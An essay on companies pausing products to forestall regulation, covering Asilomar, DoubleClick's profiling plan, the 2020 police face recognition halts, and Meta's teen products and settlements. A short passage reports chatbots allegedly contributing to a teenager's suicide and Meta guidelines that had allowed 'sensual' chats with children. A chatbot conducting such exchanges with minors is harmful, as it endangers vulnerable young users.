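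NIH was then slow to act on what it learned. Walters blames the delay on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines, and suggests that Congress's apparent readiness to create a new regulator may have slowed the process further. If so, the threat of a law prolonged the restraint after the scientific case for it had weakened.

It's harder to say how the pause affected legislation. In Denicolò's signalling model, a government learns from a firm's restraint that a rule would be affordable, but in 1974 the public learned from the scientists' restraint that the work might be dangerous. Without the letter, Congress might well have had no major bill to consider in 1977, leaving no law for restraint to delay. Once there were bills, the guidelines gave lawmakers a working alternative, and new evidence made a statute look unnecessary. Both probably mattered more than the original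 seven-month pause.

British scientists had taken part in the same debate and could read the same evidence, but from August 1978 the law required them to notify a national advisory group of their proposals. Ministers could impose this requirement under an existing workplace safety act. American officials had decided that they lacked equivalent powers, so their rule had to pass Congress. That difference may explain the lack of an American statute just as well as voluntary restraint does.

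Recombinant DNA turned out not to pose unique dangers in the laboratory, so the public lost little protection when the bills failed, but no one could have known that at the time. If the fears had been justified, the United States would have entered the commercial era with no binding rule designed for companies' research.

### Why it was easier than in an industry

Most of the leading researchers could fit into one conference hall, and few had products to sell. But they competed fiercely for discoveries, and promises alone had failed before. In the early 1970s, NIH asked outside scientists to sign an agreement on precautions before it sent them certain hybrid viruses, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them did not keep it.

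After 1976 a researcher who broke the rules could lose federal grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation in 1980, NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his access to new ones. This was close to the outside penalty that makes pledges work in Han and colleagues' model. Even so, by 1981 officials knew of three violations, none of them a threat to health, and a science writer who had spent three months in a university laboratory reported that not knowing the rules seemed almost chic among its young researchers.

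Other countries also joined in. The Office of Technology Assessment lists 28 that had guidelines or were using another country's by mid-1979. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) emphasises the European Molecular Biology Organization's role in shaping the guidelines on both continents. Without that cooperation, there might have been many head starts like the one on hepatitis B.

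### What the meeting left out

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately limited the meeting to safety, leaving aside whether anyone should alter human genes, who would profit and who should decide. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, sent the participants an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone, and asking them to extend the pause until the public was involved. The participants never formally discussed the letter. *Germ Line Gene Editing*, by Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, quotes Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private".

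There was a case for starting with safety. Researchers were eager to begin, so an accident was the most immediate danger, while gene therapy was still years away. Congress could have widened the debate in 1977, but its main bills also assumed that the research would go ahead. The narrow focus on safety had a lasting effect because the committee that took over the subject was at first made up almost entirely of scientists. It began to review proposals for human gene therapy only in the mid-1980s.

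Historians and scientists returned to these arguments around the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that such self-regulation can protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, the lead architect of an anniversary summit, described three rival accounts of the 1975 meeting: a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of research, and a self-serving attempt by an elite to avoid oversight. The record supports parts of all three. The scientists gave up experiments before anyone required it, some of their limits outlasted the evidence for them, and by 1977 many were lobbying against strict regulation. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* credits the meeting with safety protocols that are still in force in the United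 States and widely copied in other countries.

A similar pause would be harder to organise now. One person interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) about the anniversary pointed out that the tools for altering genes are now cheap and widespread, and that people other than researchers should also have a say. Scientists may still be able to hold back a technique that few of them have mastered. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who joined the anniversary meeting, was part of a group that urged researchers in December 2024 not to create "mirror" bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and nobody yet knew how to make them.

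## Online ad profiles in 2000 and police face recognition in 2020

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 largely wrote the rules that ended the pause. Technology companies, by contrast, have twice suspended a product and said they were waiting for rules that the government would write or help write. In March 2000 DoubleClick, the internet's largest advertising company, shelved a plan to attach names to people's browsing records. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew or withheld face recognition from the police. Congress has not passed a general law on either subject.

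### DoubleClick backs down

DoubleClick placed banner advertisements on other companies' websites. When a page loaded one of these advertisements, DoubleClick could read a cookie, a small file holding a unique number, on the visitor's computer and so recognise the same browser from site to site. The privacy group EPIC (2000) estimated that the company tracked people on more than 11,000 sites and had built roughly 100 million profiles. The profiles contained no names, but in November 1999 DoubleClick merged with Abacus Direct, which held the names, addresses and catalogue purchases of American households. DoubleClick planned to combine the two sets of records.

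EPIC complained to the FTC in February 2000 that the plan was unfair and deceptive, partly because DoubleClick's earlier privacy policies had promised anonymity. The FTC opened an investigation and New York's attorney general began an inquiry. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2000) reported that Michigan's attorney general was threatening to sue, that private plaintiffs had filed at least six lawsuits, and that several customers had backed away. By March the company's share price had fallen 20%, largely because of privacy concerns, according to ClickZ's *DoubleClick's Double Edge*.

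Kevin O'Connor, DoubleClick's chief executive, backed down on 2 March. In a statement that Thomas (2000) posted to a mailing list in *DCLK admits $2 billion dollar mistake*, he promised that the company would not link names to browsing "until there is agreement between government and industry on privacy standards". He added that DoubleClick had never carried out the plan and that dropping it did not affect the core business. The company would go on building anonymous profiles. Still, it was giving up something it had expected to be valuable, since it had paid well over a billion dollars in shares for Abacus.

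Bradner (2000), in *Religious conversion or pain avoidance?*, thought pain avoidance was the much more likely explanation. Within a week, O'Connor had published "The High Cost of Net Privacy" in the Wall Street Journal, which supports Bradner's view. McCullagh (2000) circulated the article in *The high cost of Net privacy, oped by DoubleClick CEO*. But the pain came mostly from customers, investors and existing law. The FTC had not yet asked Congress for a general privacy law, so O'Connor had more to fear from the agency's investigation than from any bill. The FTC closed the investigation in January 2001 without penalising the company, and DoubleClick settled with ten states the following year.

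### The advertisers' code

The industry's code is a much clearer example of restraint meant to forestall regulation. DoubleClick and seven other companies announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at an FTC workshop in November 1999. *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, says the companies wrote their guidelines "seeking to avoid new federal privacy regulations". Privacy groups discussed the drafts but complained that they could not keep or distribute any of the documents, according to the World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative*.

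FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000), published that July, describes what the members agreed to:

- websites would disclose anonymous profiling in their privacy policies and tell visitors how to refuse it;
- companies would give more prominent notice before collecting names for use in profiles;
- they would not build profiles from identifiable data about sensitive medical or financial matters or sexual behaviour, or from social security numbers;
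- an independent body would check compliance, or the companies would publish outside audits.

The code permitted the practice that DoubleClick had just suspended. A company needed people's consent before adding names to browsing records it already held, but for records it collected later, it only had to give prominent notice and let people opt out. The FTC judged that the code reasonably implemented its own privacy principles. O'Connor had promised to wait for an agreement between government and industry, and he arguably had one within five months.

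DoubleClick didn't revive the plan, probably more because of the market than because of its promise. Internet advertising collapsed in 2001, and by January 2002 the company had stopped selling ads targeted by browsing profile because too few advertisers wanted them. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008 and kept its browsing records separate from people's names unless they opted in. In 2016 Google changed that policy so that new account holders had to opt out instead. The product was therefore delayed by about sixteen years for these records. The delay was shorter for the public, because Facebook, which knew its users' names, began using their browsing on other sites to target ads in 2014.

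### The FTC waits, asks and changes its mind

The FTC judged companies by four principles: companies should tell people what data they collect, offer a choice about its use, let people see their own data, and keep it secure. Over three years, the agency gave the industry time to regulate itself, asked for a law, and then dropped the request.

| Date | The FTC's position |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | Asks for a law on children's data; gives companies time to regulate themselves on everyone else's |
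| July 1999 | Gives them more time |
| May 2000 | Asks for a general law on online privacy |
| July 2000 | Praises the NAI code but asks for a law on profiling too |
| October 2001 | A new chairman says it is too soon for a general law |

The FTC extended the wait in 1999 on little evidence of progress. According to *Privacy Online*, its May 2000 report to Congress, a 1999 survey had found that only 10% of sites posted disclosures that even touched on all four principles. The FTC's own survey in early 2000 put the share at about a fifth, and a majority of the five commissioners stopped waiting and called for legislation. Orson Swindle, who dissented, called the decision "a reversal for the Commission". Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, told the Senate that some legislation was appropriate, but that clear notice would usually be enough and the law should also cover offline business.

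The NAI code did not change the majority's mind in July. NAI members accounted for over 90% of the network advertising industry by revenue and advertisements served, but the FTC pointed out that only a law could bind the remaining 10%, new entrants and companies that later dropped out. Swindle objected to burdening the whole industry because of a tenth of it, when nobody had identified those companies or shown that they did harm. He also feared that companies would stop writing codes if the government asked for a law anyway. The majority's proposed safe harbour partly addressed this concern, because a company that followed an approved code would count as obeying the law. The NAI's members would have kept most of their code, and their competitors would have had to meet the same standard.

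Congress had not acted by October 2001, when Timothy Muris, President Bush's choice for chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, announced his agenda. In his *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris called for "more law enforcement, not more laws" and proposed increasing the agency's spending on privacy by half. He praised companies for posting privacy notices, which by his figures had spread from 2% of sites to 62% in two years, but his main reasons for waiting were different. He argued that privacy laws were hard to write well, citing a recent banking law that had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also thought it odd to regulate only online businesses, and wanted better evidence on costs now that the internet was growing more slowly.

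The threat of a law remained after the speech. eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* reported that most people on both sides expected Congress to vote on a consumer privacy bill, probably in 2002. In Internet News' *Privacy Advocates Pleased by New FTC Agenda*, the campaigner Jason Catlett doubted that Muris would sway members of Congress who already wanted a bill. The expected vote either did not happen or did not produce a law.

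Most of the NAI's founding members closed, merged or left soon after the dot-com crash, and for several years its code covered only a handful of companies. The NAI rewrote the code in 2008, after the FTC began examining targeted advertising again.

As of December 2026, the United States still has no general federal privacy law. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes major proposals in 2022, 2024 and 2026, each of which ran into disputes over how strong a national standard should be and how far it should override state law. California passed the first general state law in 2018, and nearly two dozen states had one by June 2026, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. EPIC, which had brought the DoubleClick complaint 26 years earlier, sent a witness to that month's House hearing, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions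 raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

### Three announcements in four days

A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May 2020. During the protests that followed, three large companies announced limits on face recognition, which researchers had found less accurate on people of colour.

| Company | What it stopped | What it could still do | When it might resume |
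|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Selling general-purpose face recognition to anyone | Build specialised systems | It gave no date |
| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of face comparison in criminal investigations | Help find missing people; sell other image analysis to police | After one year, later "until further notice" |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Selling face recognition to US police departments | Sell it to other customers | When a suitable national law exists |

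IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set the most demanding condition, saying that the company would wait for "a national law in place grounded in human rights" before selling facial recognition software to police (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). He wanted Congress to act because, if all the responsible companies left the market to firms "not prepared to take a stand", the people they hoped to protect might be no better off (Prothom Alo, *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*).

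None of the three companies gave up much. Microsoft had no police customers for its face recognition software. IBM's face recognition business earned little, according to press reports at the time, and only a few police forces were publicly known to use Amazon's software.

Amazon's halt was also narrower than it first appeared. The original announcement referred only to police use of its face recognition technology. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reported that, in archived copies of Amazon's terms of service, the limit to "criminal investigations" appeared only from 26 June, more than two weeks after the announcement. Techdirt had noted on the first day that the announcement did not clearly cover government users outside the police. This mattered in January 2024, when a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was customising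 Rekognition to search images and video for things like weapons and nudity. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, and that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium. The FBI would not say whether it could use the face features.

Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, claimed in a British lawsuit that the company broke its promise by selling Rekognition's biometric services to UK police. Amazon maintains that it has kept the promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. IBM returned to the field in 2023 with a contract to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. IBM said the system was not a general-purpose product. This explanation was consistent with the wording of its 2020 letter, but not with how most people had read it.

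### What lawmakers did

The federal rule that came closest to passing was a set of limits in the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act on using face recognition with police cameras. IBM supported the whole bill, and Padilla, an IBM vice president, urged Congress to pass it. The House passed the bill in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but Senate negotiations collapsed that September, mainly over whether to make it easier to sue police officers.

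Members of both chambers also introduced a separate moratorium bill two weeks after the companies' announcements. They have reintroduced it several times, most recently on 25 September 2026, but neither chamber has voted on it. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports that the latest version would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and would withhold some grants from states that did not pass matching bans. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reports that agencies could use such systems only if Congress explicitly authorised them.

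Cities and states moved faster, some of them before the companies did. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019. Boston followed two weeks after Amazon's announcement, and Portland, Oregon, in September 2020. Vermont forbade most police use that autumn. King County, Washington, which includes Amazon's home city of Seattle, was considering a ban when the company extended its halt in May 2021. The county adopted one the next month. Maine passed strict statewide limits that year. Virginia required local police to get the legislature's permission, then loosened the rule a year later. By the start of 2025, about 15 states limited police use in some way.

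Police elsewhere could buy from other suppliers. The Independent noted in 2021 that most departments already turned to lesser-known firms. These included Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs copied from the internet, and established suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software from DataWorks Plus produced a false match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed two more wrongful-arrest suits in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida, according to Mills.

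### How far the two cases differ

O'Connor's promise and Amazon's were worded alike, although DoubleClick's retreat is usually easier to be cynical about. Both companies stopped an activity, said that standards were missing and offered to wait. DoubleClick then helped write a code intended to make a federal rule unnecessary. Amazon kept its limit after Congress missed the deadline, giving up some police business, and Courthouse News reported that it did not explain the extension. If Amazon had only wanted to get through a dangerous summer, it could have let the halt lapse.

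Microsoft is harder to classify. It had been asking for federal rules since 2018, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020), and in March 2020 it backed a law in its home state of Washington that let police use face recognition under conditions such as testing and, for some purposes, a warrant. The ACLU's Washington branch opposed the law because it wanted a moratorium. A company can sincerely want regulation and also want it in time to prevent a ban, so Microsoft's restraint may have been both a stopgap until a moderate law passed and a way to prevent a strict one.

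### Did restraint remove the urgency?

In the pollution model, voluntary cuts prevent a law by leaving the public too little to gain from fighting for one. The face recognition halts could hardly have had this effect, since most police departments bought from other companies. Campaigners also kept pushing for laws. When Amazon extended its halt, the ACLU welcomed the news and asked legislatures to end police use "regardless which company is selling it".

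The fate of the policing bill is even stronger evidence. Its limits on face recognition failed with the rest of the bill in a disagreement over lawsuits against officers. That would probably have happened even if Amazon had kept selling Rekognition to police. The halts could have had a subtler effect by removing the most famous company from the dispute. The ACLU had campaigned against Amazon for two years, and Clearview and DataWorks Plus were less familiar opponents. But the bans that cities and states adopted over the following year suggest that any such effect was small.

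Amazon's one-year limit might even have added urgency. If Congress did nothing, police could use the product again in June 2021, which gave opponents a date to organise around. Amazon then extended the halt indefinitely, which kept the protection but removed the deadline. The deadline had not prompted Congress to act by then.

There is a stronger case that restraint delayed privacy law, though the delay probably came before DoubleClick's retreat. In June 1998 the FTC asked Congress to protect children's data, and Congress passed a law that October. The FTC gave companies more time on adults' data and did not ask for a general law until May 2000. If it had asked for both in 1998, Congress might have passed a broader law, and the promise of self-regulation would then have delayed protection for adults by much more than two years. But the children's law was far easier to support, and adult privacy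 affected many more businesses. After the FTC asked for a general law, Congress let about a year pass without enacting one while the agency still had a chairman who wanted it, and the agency's earlier patience was not to blame for that delay.

The FTC treated telephone sales differently. In the same speech in which he advised against a privacy law, Muris complained that people who didn't want sales calls had to rely on a voluntary list run by the marketing industry or contact each company separately. He proposed a national do-not-call list, which took effect in 2003. In both cases, Muris chaired the FTC and the industry had a voluntary scheme. But the do-not-call list was very popular, and the FTC could create it by amending an existing rule, while a general privacy law was far more complicated and needed a majority in each chamber of Congress.

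The NAI had even less to do with the later failures, because most of its founders had abandoned its code by 2003. Congress is still arguing about a federal law in 2026, and since California passed its own privacy law in 2018, supporters have disagreed mostly about whether a federal law should replace stronger state laws. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, attributes some of the defeats to lawmakers from California and other states who did not want to lose their states' laws. He also thinks Congress puts privacy behind the economy, immigration and national security.

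## Social media products for children

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998, after the FTC requested it. The law requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. Most social media companies avoided having to ask parents by setting a minimum age of 13, but many younger children joined anyway by giving a false date of birth. In 2021 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, was building a product for children under 13.

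### Instagram Kids

News of the plan leaked in March 2021, according to EPIC's *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021). Mosseri, the head of Instagram, later described an ad-free version for children aged 10 to 12. Children would need a parent's permission to join, and parents could supervise how long they spent on it and who could message them. He argued that children of this age were already using apps meant for teenagers, and that YouTube and TikTok had versions for under-13s.

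In May 2021, 44 state attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon its plan for Instagram Kids. The coalition's leader argued that Facebook had failed to protect children's safety and privacy before and should not be taken at its word, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *AG Slatery Leads Coalition Urging Facebook to Abandon Launch of Instagram Kids* (2021). State attorneys general can't ban a lawful app, but they can sue its maker for deceiving consumers or violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, so the request carried some threat of legal action.

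In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. In one company presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the surveys were small, and that girls struggling with most other problems more often said Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

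Facebook paused Instagram for Kids on 27 September, three days before a Senate hearing on Instagram and mental health (IAPP). Fortune (2021) noted that Facebook did not say it was cancelling the product. Senator Ed Markey called a pause "insufficient" and told the company to drop the product completely, according to PetaPixel's *Facebook is ‘Pausing’ Development of Instagram for Kids* (2021).

Meta has never launched the children's version of Instagram that it paused, so the pause has delayed the product by more than five years. The pause did not visibly delay any law. Attorneys general opened an investigation of Instagram within two months, and senators introduced a major bill in February 2022.

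It's unclear whether pausing Instagram Kids protected children. US states later accused Meta of routinely collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, so many of the children the new app was meant for were apparently already using ordinary Instagram, and shelving a supervised version did not remove them. The pause may have kept out other children whose parents would have allowed Instagram Kids but not ordinary Instagram. Nobody knows which group was larger.

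### Teen Accounts

Instagram's later limits put revenue at risk, unlike shelving an unreleased app, because they applied to existing users. Teen Accounts, announced in September 2024, applied automatically to users under 18. The accounts were private, and only people the teenagers followed could message them. Instagram muted notifications overnight and reminded teenagers to leave after an hour's use, though they could continue. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

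| Instagram's announcement | What changed | What lawmakers were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2021 | Reminders to take a break; parental controls promised | Mosseri testified to a Senate panel the next day |
| 9 January 2024 | Hides more posts about self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers | Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate three weeks later |
| 17 September 2024 | Teen Accounts | A House committee voted on a children's safety bill the next day |
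| 8 April 2025 | Teen Accounts extended to Facebook and Messenger; under-16s need permission to broadcast live | Senators reintroduced their bill five weeks later |
| 14 October 2025 | Content limits modelled on the PG-13 film rating | California's governor had signed several online safety laws the day before |

These dates suggest that Meta timed its announcements for lawmakers, but some of the overlap may be coincidence. By 2024 there was a hearing, vote or court date on children and social media somewhere in the United States every few weeks, so an announcement on a random day would often have fallen close to one. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for the two announcements that came one day before a hearing or vote.

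In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, published a review of 47 Instagram safety features for teenagers with academics from New York University and Northeastern University and several child safety groups. Using test accounts, they found that eight features worked as described, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the review misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with the new accounts saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. Béjar was already a prominent critic, and the review's count gave trivial features the same weight as important ones. But Meta's reply relied on its own data, which outsiders couldn't check.

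### The Kids Online Safety Act

These limits might have forestalled the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the federal bill that Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced in February 2022. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable care that features such as endless feeds do not contribute to harms to minors, including eating disorders and compulsive use.

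The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. A House committee approved an amended version the day after Instagram announced Teen Accounts. House leaders, who said they feared censorship, never brought the bill to a full vote, and it expired at the end of that Congress.

The House passed its own children's safety package in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that kept the duty, but senators still had to work out their differences with the House (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).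 If the two chambers don't agree on a text before this Congress ends in January 2027, both bills expire.

Some opponents of KOSA have no product to protect. *The Senate Should Reject KOSA's Privacy Risks* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the bill would greatly expand age checks and so weaken everyone's privacy. Technology companies are divided on the bill. Microsoft, Snap and X backed it in 2024, while NetChoice, a trade body whose members include Meta and Google, opposed it. Meta campaigns for a different law that would put most of the work on Apple and Google by making app stores verify ages and get parents' approval for downloads.

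### State laws, juries and a settlement

States passed laws while Congress debated, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued to block many of them. Judges blocked California's 2022 law on the design of online services for children before it took effect, and in 2025 struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for minors' accounts. NetChoice argued in such cases that companies already gave parents tools, much as the games industry had cited its rating board in *Brown*. These voluntary features therefore had some value in court, even if they did not persuade any legislators.

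The companies' record in court worsened during 2025. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. It also let Mississippi enforce its social media law while a challenge continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on accounts for children under 14.

Juries then put pressure on Meta without any new law. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. In August four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, in a case that began with the 2021 investigation. Meta said in a court filing that penalties could reach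 $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August, less than ten days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion and the maximum at about $17 billion. *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) reports a separate deal with Texas worth more than $1 billion.

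Courts can enforce these limits, so, like the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement, they are not voluntary restraint. They still help measure depth, because they show how much further Meta could go than it had gone by choice. The terms in the right-hand column come mainly from Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

| | Teen Accounts, 2024 | Settlement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
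| Daily use | A reminder after 60 minutes | A two-hour limit across Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can lift |
| Night | Notifications muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Feeds and posting blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| School hours | No special limit | Most notifications muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. |
| Who checks | Meta | An independent auditor, who reports to the states |
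| How long it lasts | As long as Meta likes | Ten years for most terms |

Even these terms leave much unchanged. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that they don't address infinite scroll, the feed that never ends. Most of the auditor's recommendations are non-binding, and the public probably won't see the reports. Béjar, who testified at the trial, told PBS that a two-hour limit was like rationing cigarettes or alcohol. He would rather change what Meta's algorithms recommend.

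The states' settlement with Meta may have secured concessions that they could not have won through legislation. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports some observers' concern that the concessions would fail constitutional review if a law or court order imposed them. The First Amendment restricts what a government can force on a company, but a company can agree to limits it could have fought.

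Meta also used the settlement to deal with free riding. About $5 billion depends on rivals, including TikTok and YouTube, accepting similar limits and paying comparable sums. If they do, Meta's own daily limit falls from two hours to one, according to KTVU's *Facebook and Instagram’s new limits on kids under settlement*. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok followed a month later with a deal that gives Alabama $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Cigarette makers in 1969 needed Congress to bind the whole industry, whereas Meta is trying to do so by giving the states a financial reason to pursue its rivals.

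### Australia's minimum age

Australia chose a simpler rule than KOSA. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

The government counted 4.7 million accounts closed by the platforms in the first week or so, and Meta's own count was 1.54 million by the end of November 2026, according to a first-anniversary article by 柳 (2026), *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？*. But one child may hold several accounts, and opening a new one was easy. The same article reports a survey by Australia's online safety regulator in which more than 80% of children aged 10 to 15 were still using restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. In a University of Chicago study that followed young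 users, about a quarter complied in the first few months and only 6% by the middle of the year.

Researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one (Xinhua, *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban*, 2026). Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample was small, and without a comparison country the researchers couldn't tell whether use would otherwise have risen. *'You can just lie about your age'* (Kaye, 2026) likewise found little change after a year.

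CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports the Australian government's accusation that platforms, which had opposed the law, were complying slowly to discourage other countries from copying it. Meta's total of closed accounts more than doubled between the end of June and the end of November. This suggests that Meta could have closed more accounts sooner, but it could also reflect better age detection. If the accusation is right, companies can delay a law's effect even after it passes. The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026) describes further reforms that may work better.

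Other countries acted before the results were known. Brazil passed a law in September 2025 that requires platforms to link under-16s' accounts to a parent's. In November 2025, Denmark's government announced an agreement on a minimum age of 15, and Malaysia announced a limit of 16. In January 2026, France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15. Britain and the European Union already had broader laws requiring platforms to protect children from harmful content and design.

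### Chatbots for minors

AI companies faced similar accusations soon after their products reached teenagers. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide. On 29 October 2025, after a year of smaller changes, the company said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. It offered minors tools for making stories and videos instead.

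The threat of regulation was close. A day earlier, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The FTC had been questioning Character.AI and six other companies since September. California's governor had just signed a law that requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and vetoed a stricter bill that might have kept many of the products from children altogether. Character.AI therefore did much more than the only new law it faced required.

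Character.AI said it was responding to questions from regulators and to news reports about what teenagers might encounter. It also faced several lawsuits from families, which it agreed to settle in January 2026. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it gave up a modest share of its current audience, though perhaps a larger share of its future one. Teenagers could still turn to general-purpose chatbots and other companion apps, so the halt was a substantial restriction but covered little of the market.

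Meta moved in smaller steps. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, and Hawley opened an investigation the next day. Two weeks later Meta said its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, and it restricted which AI characters they could use. In October it promised controls that would let parents turn the characters off. On 23 January 2026, ten days before jury selection in the New Mexico case, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general AI assistant. The suspension does not fit the definition of interim restraint, because Meta was waiting for its own product rather than for a law.

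Neither company's limits stopped the federal bills. Mullin lists the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act among the measures before the Senate committee in August 2026. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four proposals covering chatbots and addictive design. The committee acted nine months after Character.AI's halt. At the time, some senators were calling the House's package "toothless".

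### The same pledge in different countries

Instagram announced Teen Accounts on the same day for the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which allows an unusually direct comparison between countries. In Australia, they did not visibly slow the passage of an age limit. The prime minister had promised one a week before the announcement. His government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024, and Parliament passed it eight days later with support from the main opposition party.

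| Jurisdiction | What the law did | What restraint can explain |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Rival House and Senate bills in 2026 | Little; the dispute over KOSA began before Teen Accounts |
| US states | Many laws, some blocked in court; a binding settlement with Meta | Perhaps some help to the companies in court |
| Australia | Minimum age of 16 from December 2025 | No visible delay |
| Britain and the EU | General duties to protect children online | No visible delay |

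The United States differs from Australia in ways that would have affected legislation with or without a pledge. An Australian government that controls the lower house and has the opposition's support can pass a law in days, while 91 senators could not make the House vote on KOSA. Australia also has no equivalent of the First Amendment, although its courts protect political communication and opponents have challenged the age limit there. The main American bill would regulate design, which gives opponents more to argue about than a single age limit. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) traces the impasse to the duty of care. In 2025 Congress did pass a narrower law, which Meta supported, requiring platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent.

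Voluntary restraint could have mattered to a few House members who wanted a reason to delay. Their private papers might show this, as the senators' papers might in the liquor case. But in public, House leaders objected to censorship and did not argue that Instagram had already solved the problem.

Meta attributes its limits to concern for teenagers and parents, and says they can't work unless the whole industry adopts them. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told News From The States that "teens move fluidly across dozens of apps". Platformer was unimpressed by the company's new claim to leadership, since Meta had complained in 2023 that the attorneys general were suing instead of working with the industry on common standards. But Meta has been fairly consistent in asking for rules that cover its competitors, which it would want whether it cared about children or only about losing users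 to TikTok. The timing of its concessions reveals more about its motives. Meta could have set a firm daily limit in 2024 but chose a reminder that teenagers could ignore, and it accepted the firm limit only after two jury verdicts and a week of trial.

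## Frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

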